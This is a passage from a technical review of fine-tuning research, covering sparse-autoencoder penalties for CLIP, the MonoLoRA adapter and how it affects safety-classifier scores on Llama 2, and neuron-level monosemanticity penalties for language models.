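The residual penalty holds the SAE's reconstruction error for each image at its original value. This error, the part of a vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, is e = r − W_dec s, so the penalized term Δr − W_dec Δs equals eᶠᵗ − e⁰. Morelli and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary, the set of all vectors that its directions can add up to. But 2,048 directions in a space of 512 dimensions almost certainly span the whole space, so this would exclude nothing. With both penalties in force, an image's vector can move freely only along the directions of its 16 active features, which cover at most 16 of the 512 dimensions.

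One of Morelli and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a pirate ship that CLIP classified as a schooner. Suppose the SAE has six features and keeps the two largest, and each feature's direction is one coordinate of the vector. The first three features stand for schooners, pirate ships and grey skies, and the other three are zero throughout. The pretrained model gives the photograph the values 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3. The first two features are active, and the SAE drops the 0.3 for grey sky, which is the reconstruction error. The table shows four possible results of fine-tuning.

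| Change | Schooner | Pirate ship | Grey sky | L_new | L_resid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing features reweighted | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with a slight drift | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| New feature becomes active | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Old feature fades | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

In the first case, the pirate ship feature overtakes the schooner feature, which corrects the mistake without a penalty, as happened with the real photograph under SAE-FT. In the second case, the grey sky feature grows but stays out of the top two, so the penalty on new features doesn't apply. The residual penalty does apply, because the reconstruction error has grown from 0.3 to 0.8. Squaring that increase of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25.

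In the third case, the grey sky feature becomes active and replaces the pirate ship feature. The penalty on new features is 1.6/6, or 0.27. The residual penalty is larger because the SAE no longer reconstructs the 1.0 for pirate ship.

In the last case, both penalties are small even though the pirate ship feature has nearly vanished and the SAE no longer counts it as active. The SAE always keeps two features, so it replaces pirate ship with grey sky, whose value is still 0.3. SAE-FT thus penalizes adding a strong new feature much more than letting an old one fade. This may be one reason SAE-FT preserved only 78% of the active features on ImageNet.

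That 78% is still far above the 19% of ordinary fine-tuning. CKA was 0.99 and the FVU was 0.25, so the original SAE still describes the fine-tuned model. The penalties push directly for such values, so these results mainly confirm that training worked as intended. The drop in feature entropy from 2.63 to 2.36 is more informative. Its size suggests that it is the entropy of each feature's share of an image's total activation. If so, the typical image went from the equivalent of about 14 equally strong features to about 11. The active features also pointed more towards the correct class's vector, with average cosine similarity rising from 0.058 to 0.086. The model keeps most of its features but relies more on those that help with the task.

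### Accuracy on ImageNet and beyond

Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for ten epochs and tested it on four shifted versions of the dataset: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong), ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected in the same way as the originals). Accuracy is in percent, and the last column averages the four shifted tests.

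| Model | ImageNet | R | A | Sketch | V2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 68.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 49.1 | 71.7 | 59.1 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 78.5 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

SAE-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points on the shifted tests and by 1.6 points on ImageNet. It also beat the pretrained model on every test, so it did more than preserve CLIP's existing robustness. SAE-FT led the best earlier methods, which averaged 64.4% on the shifted tests, by 0.2 points. That lead means little because Morelli and colleagues took the results for the other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, from earlier papers whose set-ups may have differed slightly.

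The gains on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 are the most relevant to overfitting, because both contain new photographs of the same kind as the training images. Morelli and colleagues do not report training accuracy, so it is unclear whether SAE-FT also fits the training images less closely.

The fine-tuned encoder also transferred well to other datasets when combined with CLIP's original text vectors. Average accuracy on the four datasets mentioned above was 87.8%, compared with 83.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 86.7% for pretrained CLIP. Fine-tuning on ImageNet with SAE-FT raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by three points, to 71.2%. This test favors methods that change the image vectors little, because the text vectors are not updated to match.

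With the larger ViT-L/14, SAE-FT reached 86.5% on ImageNet and 76.0% on the shifted tests, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.7% and 65.2%. The pretrained model had scored 72.0% on the shifted tests, so ordinary fine-tuning lowered that score by 6.8 points. StarFT, an earlier method, scored slightly higher than SAE-FT on the shifted tests, at 76.2%, but it also trains the text encoder and needs extra text from a language model.

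Although SAE-FT relies on the pretrained model's existing features, it improved results on two tasks where that model was weak. On wildlife camera photographs from new locations, CLIP's F1 score (which accounts for both missed animals and false detections, out of 100) was only 11.0 before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 35.6 and SAE-FT to 38.1, with a spread of 1.6 between runs. On satellite images, accuracy for the worst-performing group in the shifted test was 18.7% before fine-tuning, 40.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.8% after SAE-FT. CLIP apparently had useful features for both tasks, but its text vectors used them poorly.

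All of these experiments concern the robustness a model loses when it is fine-tuned on a full dataset with its original labels. They do not test label noise or few-shot training, where Zhang and colleagues found their largest gains. The closest they come to scarce data is a set of 5,640 texture images in 47 classes. On that set, SAE-FT reached 79.2% and ordinary fine-tuning 77.8%, but a plain penalty on the size of Δr reached 79.0%.

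SAE-FT might help with wrong labels because, with symmetric noise, an image seldom has active features that point to its wrong label. To fit a boathouse labelled "violin", the model would usually have to activate new features, which the penalty discourages. But the classifier can also change, and it could learn to use the existing features differently, as the adapted model did with the cars. An experiment with added label noise would show which effect is stronger.

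### Cost and the choice of dictionary

SAE-FT adds about 5% to the computing time for ten epochs on ImageNet. On one NVIDIA A100 processor, storing the pretrained model's vectors took 56 minutes and training the SAE took 14, compared with about 18 hours for fine-tuning. The frozen copy of the encoder takes up nearly 600 megabytes of additional memory. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the SAE, so predictions take no more computation than before. The same SAE can be reused in further fine-tuning runs of the same CLIP model.

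The overall strength λ has only a moderate effect. Raising it from 50 to 90 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raised the shifted-test average from 64.3% to 64.7%. The main results use λ = 70.

The design of the SAE matters much more. Morelli and colleagues varied the number of active features, K, and the size of the dictionary. The last column is the average over the four shifted tests.

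| K | Dictionary size | ImageNet | Shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 81.8 | 62.2 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 82.4 | 62.2 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 82.9 | 64.6 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 81.6 | 62.4 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 82.6 | 60.7 |

Every change from the default lowered scores on the shifted tests by at least 2.2 points. With K = 32, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 5.5 points to 1.6.

These differences may exaggerate the sensitivity, because Morelli and colleagues tuned the penalties for the default SAE and kept them fixed for the others. L_new divides by the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary halves the penalty on each new feature. A larger K also lets each image's vector move freely in more directions, so K = 32 may need stronger penalties.

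Poorly chosen penalty strength is a less convincing explanation for the smaller dictionary's results. The penalty for each new feature is twice as large with that dictionary, but when the researchers strengthened the penalties for the default SAE, results on the shifted tests improved slightly. With the smaller dictionary, they fell by 2.4 points. The residual penalty also changes with the dictionary, so only a separate search for the best penalty strengths for each SAE would test this explanation properly. Until then, anyone using SAE-FT on a new model should expect to tune the SAE as well as the penalties.

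### The stability of dictionary features

Preserving a feature makes most sense if it belongs to the model and is not an accident of how the SAE was trained. Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries because they start from different random weights. Researchers usually count two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. The studies below all used language models, so they apply to CLIP only by analogy.

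Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. With K = 64, 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Features were more stable at lower values of K. With K = 32, 62% were stable and 5% unstable. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

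K had a more drastic effect in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026; a different Lim) trained three SAEs at each setting and counted a feature as stable if it appeared in all three. The share of stable features was 64% at K = 64, 56% at K = 128 and 3% at K = 256. At K = 256, most features were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. At the two lower settings, matched features were usually active on the same tokens, so the matches were not just geometric coincidences.

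A second study of the same layer of Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook's *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), found far less agreement. Fewer than 2% of features passed when both encoder and decoder directions had to match one to one, and fewer than 10% passed on decoder similarity alone. The dictionaries were twice as large, and the length of training may also have differed, which matters because the share of stable features in the first study (excluding those that matched in only one of the other two runs) rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

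Jedryszek and Crook then added a penalty on the SAE's squared weights, which raised the proportion of strictly shared features to about 35% of those still in use. The penalty also disabled most of the dictionary. With K = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained, so the number of strictly shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the rise in percentage.

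The CLIP dictionary activates only 16 features per image, which should make its features more stable if the pattern in language models carries over. Unstable features may also do little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity, and this still damaged the reconstruction much less than removing the stable ones. SAE-FT penalizes new features in proportion to their activation, so weak and rarely active ones should contribute little to the loss.

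Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation for the instability is more troubling for SAE-FT. The unstable features of different runs cover nearly the same subspace, but the directions within it differ from run to run. Suppose one SAE has separate features for grey skies and rough water, while another has one feature for stormy scenes and one for the contrast between sky and water. Making the sky greyer in a stormy picture only strengthens an active feature in the first SAE, but it can activate the contrast feature in the second. SAE-FT would then penalize the change with the second SAE but not with the first. Morelli and colleagues average their main results over three training runs, which mostly differ by about 0.1 points, but they do not say whether each run had its own SAE.

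A convincing label doesn't prove that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could score highly. The feature that Morelli and colleagues associate with pirate ships would be more credible if it reappeared in several independently trained SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary with far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear when an SAE is retrained, and briefly trained the result. The dictionary reconstructed the model's vectors almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Fine-tuning CLIP once with such a dictionary and once with a dictionary of random directions would test whether SAE-FT's accuracy depends on having the right features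 or only on limiting how far each image's vector can move.

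## Sparse low-rank adapters for language models

An image classifier has one feature vector just before its output, so non-negative fine-tuning can apply its ReLU there. A language model has no such obvious place, because it computes a vector for every token in each of dozens of layers, and any of these could count as its features. Zhang and colleagues' method, MonoLoRA, therefore constrains the changes that fine-tuning makes inside the layers. It adds ReLUs to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune large language models efficiently.

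### Low-rank adaptation

A layer of a language model multiplies its input vector x by weight matrices. LoRA leaves the pretrained matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

y = W₀x + ABx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has r rows and k columns and reduces the input to r numbers. A has d rows and r columns and turns those r numbers into a change to each of the d outputs. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. Most papers swap the names A and B. Implementations also multiply ABx by a constant, usually α/r or α/√r (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026).

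Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, using LoRA with r = 8. Each query matrix in the model has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. The two LoRA matrices for it have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. They adapted the query and value matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens each token draws on and what it takes from them. Over 32 layers, this makes about 4.2 million trainable weights, far fewer than the model's 7 billion. But that is still about 840 weights for each of the 5,000 training examples, so the adapter can still overfit.

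*LoRA* (2021) introduced the method and reports that it cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. After training, users can add AB to W₀ and discard the adapter, so the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original.

### Three ReLUs inside the adapter

The October 2024 preprint of *Beyond Interpretability* gives the formula for MonoLoRA, which the published version omits:

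y = W₀x + σ(Aσ(Bσ(x)))

Here σ is the ReLU. Suppose a small layer has three inputs, two outputs and a rank of 2. The rows of B are (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), and the rows of A are (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5). For the input (2, −1, 1), LoRA and MonoLoRA compute the following.

| Step | LoRA | MonoLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the adapter | (2, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| After multiplying by B | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
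| After the middle ReLU | no ReLU | (3, 0) |
| After multiplying by A | (−0.5, −1) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Change to the outputs | (−0.5, −1) | (1.5, 0) |

With the same weights and input, LoRA lowers both outputs, while MonoLoRA raises one and leaves the other alone.

The input ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the adapter treats inputs of −0.1 and −3 identically. If positive and negative values are about equally common, the adapter loses about half of its input for each token. The pretrained matrix W₀ still receives all of x.

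The middle ReLU acts on the adapter's r inner values (eight in Llama's adapters). For each positive value, the adapter adds a multiple of the corresponding column of A, and columns whose values are zero contribute nothing. These inner values are the closest thing in the adapter to features that could each have a single meaning.

The output ReLU means that the adapter can raise an output of W₀x or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. These increases can still have positive or negative effects later in the model. A higher query value can raise or lower the attention to an earlier token, depending on the sign of the number it multiplies, and the value outputs pass through another matrix with weights of both signs. But unlike LoRA, MonoLoRA can't raise an output for some tokens and lower the same output for others, so it has to use different outputs for the two directions.

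The output ReLU also means that the change is no longer strictly low-rank. All the changes that one standard LoRA adapter makes lie in the space spanned by the r columns of A. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) suggests that LoRA's changes may effectively cover many more than r dimensions, but only the combined effect of several adapted layers can do this. In MonoLoRA, even a single adapter's changes can cover more than r dimensions, because the ReLU acts on each output separately, setting it to zero if it is negative.

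Finally, users can't merge MonoLoRA into the pretrained weights, because no single matrix reproduces a function that treats positive and negative inputs differently. The adapter has to run alongside W₀ for every token. This adds only 0.4% to W₀'s arithmetic, but the extra steps take time. *LoRA* lists having no such delay as an advantage over earlier adapters, and MonoLoRA lacks that advantage.

### Starting values that allow the adapter to learn

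LoRA training normally starts with random values in the inner matrix and zeros in the outer one. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that the adapter therefore contributes nothing at first, so training begins from the unaltered pretrained model. The outer matrix can still learn because its gradient depends on the inner values, which are not zero.

With MonoLoRA, the same start would prevent all learning. If A contains only zeros, every input to the output ReLU is zero. PyTorch and other common software set the ReLU's slope at zero to zero, so no gradient would reach A or B. The adapter's output would stay at zero, and the fine-tuned model would perform exactly like the original. Putting the zeros in B instead would not help, because the middle ReLU would then block the gradient.

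MonoLoRA did change Llama's results, so Zhang and colleagues must have departed from this recipe. Neither version of the paper gives the starting values, and the instructions published with their code cover only the image experiments. They may have used small random values in both matrices, in which case the adapter would have raised about half of the outputs for each token before training began. Or their code may have no output ReLU. The usual zero start would then work, but the adapter could also lower outputs, so they would have tested a different method from the one in the formula.

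### Fine-tuning Llama 2 on film reviews and instructions

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even if the new data is harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested whether MonoLoRA preserves this behavior, which they call alignment, better than LoRA does.

The researchers used two fine-tuning tasks with 5,000 examples each. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and they prompted the model to respond only "positive" or "negative". Dolly contains instructions with answers written by people. They trained for 20 epochs on SST-2 (about 6,250 steps) and one epoch on Dolly (about 1,250 steps). They measured accuracy on SST-2 and ROUGE-L on Dolly. ROUGE-L scores how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

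To measure alignment, Zhang and colleagues gave the models requests from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled for harmful content, and scored the replies with two other language models. The first, Google's ShieldGemma-9B, checks a text against written guidelines. They used its guidelines on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and averaged the four scores. The second, BeaverTails-7B, is a classifier trained on the BeaverTails collection. Lower scores are better on both. The preprint and the published version give the same results.

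| Task | Model | ShieldGemma average | BeaverTails | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.90 | 88.65 |
| SST-2 | LoRA | 7.90 | 20.60 | 92.78 |
| SST-2 | MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.00 | 94.84 |
| Dolly | Before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.90 | 10.21 |
| Dolly | LoRA | 6.12 | 23.80 | 14.08 |
| Dolly | MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.60 | 14.48 |

On SST-2, MonoLoRA's ShieldGemma score is less than half of LoRA's, and its accuracy is two points higher. But the three models score almost the same on the BeaverTails classifier, so by that measure ordinary LoRA did no damage on this task for MonoLoRA to prevent.

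Zhang and colleagues report no error bars, but the uncertainty can be roughly estimated from the sample sizes. They tested on 1,000 samples, and all the BeaverTails scores are multiples of 0.1, which is consistent with each being the percentage of 1,000 replies that the classifier flagged. With about 200 flagged replies per model, chance alone could easily produce the gaps of 0.6 and 1.2 points between LoRA and MonoLoRA. The SST-2 accuracies are consistent with the dataset's standard validation set of 872 sentences, of which LoRA would have classified 809 correctly and MonoLoRA 827. That difference of 18 sentences, possibly from a single training run, is encouraging but not conclusive.

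### One-word answers and safety scores

ShieldGemma's scores on SST-2 are hard to interpret because the training taught the model to answer in one word. After 20 epochs of this, the model may also answer a request for dangerous instructions with "negative". That reply is harmless but isn't a refusal, and a safety classifier was probably trained on few replies like it.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in experiments that used LoRA to fine-tune four newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. One task, ARC, consists of school science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the fine-tuned models then answered safety prompts with single letters too, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these replies as unsafe. For Qwen 3 8B, the share of replies marked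 harmful rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the classifier misclassified a loss of capability as a loss of safety. The rise was much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.1% to 6.5%, so the problem may not have affected Llama 2 as severely.

LoRA's score of 7.90 may therefore partly reflect replies that were meaningless rather than harmful. MonoLoRA's 3.53 is also oddly far below the original model's 4.83. Film reviews contain nothing about refusing dangerous requests, so the lower score may reflect a change in the form of the replies. It is also unclear whether the ShieldGemma classifier judged the model's reply alone or the request as well, because its guidelines, as Zhang and colleagues print them, describe what "the prompt" must not contain. Reading a few dozen replies from each model would clear up much of this. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend always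 reporting perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model, because incoherent replies tend to have high values.

Dolly is a better test because its answers are ordinary text. On Dolly, LoRA raised the ShieldGemma score by 1.29 points and MonoLoRA raised it by 1.21, so MonoLoRA prevented only 6% of the increase. MonoLoRA scored slightly worse than LoRA on harassment and slightly better in the other three categories. On the BeaverTails classifier, the increase was 1.7 points for MonoLoRA and 2.9 for LoRA, but this 1.2-point gap could easily be chance.

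The published version adds results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, for the models fine-tuned on Dolly. All three models average 0.47, and LoRA and MonoLoRA have identical scores in every subject group. Zhang and colleagues argue that this fits their claim, since MonoLoRA should help only where fine-tuning does damage, and fine-tuning did no damage here. That is reasonable, but the only large benefit in the language-model experiments is still the improvement in ShieldGemma's scores on SST-2.

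### What the zeros measure

Zhang and colleagues counted the zeros among the adapter's intermediate activations as a substitute for measuring whether any feature of the language models has a single meaning. With MonoLoRA, 36.7% were zero on SST-2 texts and 45.5% on the safety requests. After training on Dolly, the figures were 40.0% on Dolly texts and 38.7% on the safety requests. LoRA had none, because without a ReLU its values are almost never exactly zero.

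These percentages are all somewhat lower than we would expect without any training. A ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero if the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, so training seems to have made the adapters less sparse, if anything. By comparison, the sparse features in the image experiments were zero around 90% of the time. If the count covers the eight inner values of each adapter, about five were active on a typical token from a film review. It is hard to see how so few features, active so often, could each stand for one concept.

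The benefit is also not proportional to the amount of sparsity. On the safety requests, the share of zeros was only modestly higher after SST-2 (45.5%) than after Dolly (38.7%), but MonoLoRA lowered the ShieldGemma score relative to LoRA by 4.37 points after SST-2 and by 0.08 after Dolly.

All these zeros are inside the adapter. W₀ still produces the model's own features, which can be as dense and as mixed in meaning as before. MonoLoRA adds to these features without separating them, and an addition could raise an output that already responds to several concepts. Researchers could check what happens to the features by applying an SAE to the model before and after fine-tuning with each method, as *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* does for ordinary LoRA.

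The experiment also provides little direct evidence about overfitting. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues describe MonoLoRA's alignment as more "resilient to overfitting", while in the published version they write of a lower risk of "compromising learned capabilities". The later wording is more accurate, because harm scores measure how much of its earlier training the model has lost, not how closely it fits the new examples. A model can lose its refusals without overfitting the film reviews, or the reverse. Twenty epochs on 5,000 sentences is long enough for LoRA to memorize many of them, so its lower validation accuracy may well be due to overfitting. Confirming this would require the training accuracies of both LoRA and MonoLoRA, which the researchers do not report. They also did not vary the number of examples or add wrong labels, as they did with images.

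### A smaller change to the model

MonoLoRA may preserve more of the model's earlier behavior simply because it changes the model less. If positive and negative values are equally common, each ReLU halves the average squared size of the vector that passes through it. With random weights of the same size, three ReLUs would leave one eighth of the average squared size, so MonoLoRA's change to the outputs would be about 35% as large as LoRA's (√(1/8) ≈ 0.35). The ReLUs also block part of the gradient, so training may increase the weights more slowly.

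A smaller change could also explain the better accuracy on SST-2. Long training on a small sample often continues past the point of best validation accuracy, and a weaker adapter would go less far past that point.

But if MonoLoRA only moved the model a shorter distance in the same direction as LoRA, its ShieldGemma score on SST-2 should be between 4.83 and 7.90. It is 3.53, so either the direction changed too or the score is unreliable. On Dolly, a smaller change should have reduced both the task gain and the harm, but MonoLoRA gained slightly more than LoRA with almost the same harm. These differences are too small to rule out a smaller change in the same direction, but they do not support it.

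The simplest control would be LoRA with a smaller scaling factor. Zhang and colleagues used α = 4 for rank 8, so the usual factor is 0.5. Reducing α to about 1.4 would shrink the adapter's initial effect as much as the three ReLUs do. Fewer epochs or a lower learning rate could also be tried. If one of these settings matched MonoLoRA on accuracy and harm, the ReLUs would offer no special benefit. Penalties on the adapter are another option. In a separate project, *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang found that a model's world knowledge is mainly in its lower layers, and they regularize the adapters differently from layer to layer to preserve it. Removing MonoLoRA's ReLUs one at a time would show which of them matters.

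### Later adapters and tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a test of MonoLoRA on a newer model. Most later adapters with "sparse" in their names make the weights sparse, not the activations. *Super-Tuning* (2026) describes sparse adaptation as changing only some of the weights, usually the same ones throughout training. *Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a language model that has had many of its weights set to zero to save computation. Its method removes entries from the LoRA update to match the model's sparse weights, so users can merge the two after training. In both cases, the update is still a fixed matrix, and every token may activate all of it.

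LoRA of rank r is a sum of r rank-one pieces, each of which measures how far the input extends in one direction and adds a multiple of another direction to the output. An adapter that used only some of these pieces for each token would have sparse activations without a ReLU, and the active pieces could still have negative values. *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (2026) treats the pieces as "experts" and proposes a "noise-floor squelch" for them, named after the radio circuit that mutes a receiver when the signal is too weak. Comparing such a design with MonoLoRA could separate the effect of having few active pieces from the effect of forbidding negative values.

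Other variants of LoRA address the loss of refusals directly. *SaLoRA* (2025), which shares an author with *Beyond Interpretability*, adds a safety module computed from harmful prompts and their safe responses. Its experiments cover four language models. SafeLoRA compares a chat model's weights with its weights before safety training, and uses the difference to correct the LoRA update afterwards. MonoLoRA needs neither harmful prompts nor a second set of weights, which would be an advantage if it worked as well as these methods.

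Vishnubhotla and colleagues report results for SafeLoRA that MonoLoRA would have to match. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached 68.5% accuracy with LoRA, and Llama Guard marked 6.9% of its replies to unsafe prompts as harmful. The most accurate SafeLoRA version reached 67.8%, with 3.2% of replies marked harmful. Answers in this task include written reasoning, so single-word replies are less of a problem. On a set of harder science questions, however, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9% and raised the share of harmful replies from 3.6% to 6.7%.

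In those experiments, measured safety also depended on which prompts were used and when in training the model was tested. Compared with the original Llama 3.1 8B, the version fine-tuned on mathematics looked safer on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another, drawn from BeaverTails. Harm rates generally rose in the first two epochs and fell later. Zhang and colleagues compared LoRA and MonoLoRA at only one point in training on each task, using prompts from a single collection. A new test should tune each method separately for task accuracy, then compare harm scores on several sets of prompts.

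## Feature-level penalties in language model fine-tuning

MonoLoRA constrains only the adapter, so the model's own features can remain as mixed in meaning as before. Other methods act on those features directly, but researchers disagree about whether to encourage single-meaning neurons (a neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, the simplest kind of feature). One group suppresses neurons that seem to have a single meaning, while another adds a penalty meant to produce more of them, and both groups report better performance.

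### Suppressing neurons with rare, strong responses

Larger models seemed to have fewer monosemantic neurons, and Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *Learning from Emergence* that this is one reason those models perform better. If so, a small model should improve if training makes its neurons less monosemantic. (This Wang is not the first author of *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*.)

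The Monosemantic Scale is a score for identifying monosemantic neurons. It compares a neuron's value on the current input with its values on earlier inputs, and is high when the current value is far from the neuron's usual level, relative to its usual variation. A neuron that normally stays between 0.1 and 0.3 but jumps to 4 for one sentence would score very high. The score needs no concept labels and takes little enough computation to use during training.

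The score measures how unusual a feature's response is, not what the response means. A hypothetical feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles would score high on mentions of either. A feature that tracks a word's position in its sentence would score low, although it has only one meaning.

Wang, Di and colleagues argue that switching these neurons off doesn't make a network more polysemantic. One reason is that a neuron held at a constant value passes no gradient back, so it doesn't learn to respond to other inputs. Their method, Reversed Deactivation, instead alters the selected neurons' activations so that training discourages such responses, without adding a term to the loss.

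The researchers applied the method to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuning. They also applied the method to Swin, an image transformer, and to ConvGRU, a recurrent network for image sequences.

BERT may have overfit less, but an average task score doesn't show whether it did. A network can easily use a neuron that responds to only a few training examples to memorize them. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues saw a related failure when their network kept its features single-meaning by fitting a fixed subset of the images. Suppressing rare, strong responses could therefore work much like dropout, a regularizer that sets random activations to zero during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

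In a follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), Wang, Di and colleagues moved from fine-tuning to shortened pretraining runs. They trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and added a penalty on 2% of the neurons. They also checked their measure against sparse probing, which looks for a few neurons whose values predict a known concept. These runs provide little evidence about overfitting to a small dataset, because pretraining uses so much text.

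### The disputed link with model size

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) dispute the link between model size and monosemanticity. They trace the claim to Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who estimated superposition from each neuron's weights. The 2024 paper shares an author with *Beyond Interpretability*.

The estimate assumes that n concepts share two dimensions and point in evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a regular polygon. Neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of cos(2π/n). With more than four concepts, neighbours overlap, and a neuron for one concept needs a negative bias to stay silent when only its neighbour is present. If w is the neuron's vector of input weights and b its bias, the estimate is

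b‖w‖ = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

The right-hand side is 0 for four concepts, −1 for six and −2.4 for eight, so a more negative product suggests more superposition.

By this measure, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than the larger Pythia-6.9B, as the hypothesis predicts, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. Yan and colleagues also found no consistent relationship with size among GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. The GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion weights were more monosemantic than the one with 355 million, while GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, was less monosemantic than all three. They add that comparisons between such models are unreliable because the models also differ in their training data and methods.

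This weakens the reason for trying Reversed Deactivation, but the method still improved GLUE scores, perhaps for another reason, such as limiting memorization. Yan and colleagues compared their method with other ways of training on preferences, not with Reversed Deactivation.

### Decorrelation as a substitute measure

Llama models have no biases in these layers, so the product b‖w‖ is not available for them. Yan and colleagues instead use feature decorrelation, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activation vectors of two different inputs. To justify this, they consider a linear network Z = WX, where each column of X is an input. If different concepts have perpendicular directions, WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D. If the inputs are also perpendicular and of length one, so that XᵀX = I, they write

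ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX = D

A diagonal ZᵀZ means that the activations of different inputs are uncorrelated. But the last step is not generally valid, because substituting D for WᵀW gives XᵀDX, which equals D only in special cases, such as when each input contains exactly one concept.

The earlier example of fur and metal shows that a polysemantic coordinate can have higher decorrelation than a monosemantic one. The monosemantic coordinate h = x₁ is positive for every picture with fur, so any two such pictures have a cosine similarity of 1 and a decorrelation of 0. The polysemantic coordinate h = x₁ − x₂ is positive for a cat and negative for a car, so their cosine similarity is −1 and their decorrelation is 2, the highest possible. One dimension is an extreme case, but the problem also occurs in higher dimensions, because rotating the whole space mixes the meanings of all the coordinates without changing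 any cosine similarity.

The penalty is

L_dec = ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. If each row of z is the activation vector of one input, scaled to length one, the entries of zzᵀ are the cosine similarities between inputs. The penalty is then lowest when no two inputs in a batch resemble each other. Suppose a model has one coordinate each for violence, knives and money, and represents a stabbing as (1, 1, 0) and an armed robbery as (1, 0, 1). Each coordinate has a single meaning, but the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both involve violence, and the penalty discourages this. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) incur no penalty, although both coordinates are active in both.

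The two sides measure different things. The Monosemantic Scale compares a neuron's value with its own past values, while decorrelation compares whole vectors between inputs. A network could therefore satisfy both recommendations by losing its rare, strong responses while becoming more decorrelated. Neither measure tests whether a neuron has a single meaning.

### Adding the penalty to preference training

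Yan and colleagues add L_dec to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for fine-tuning a language model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The DPO loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(m), with m = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

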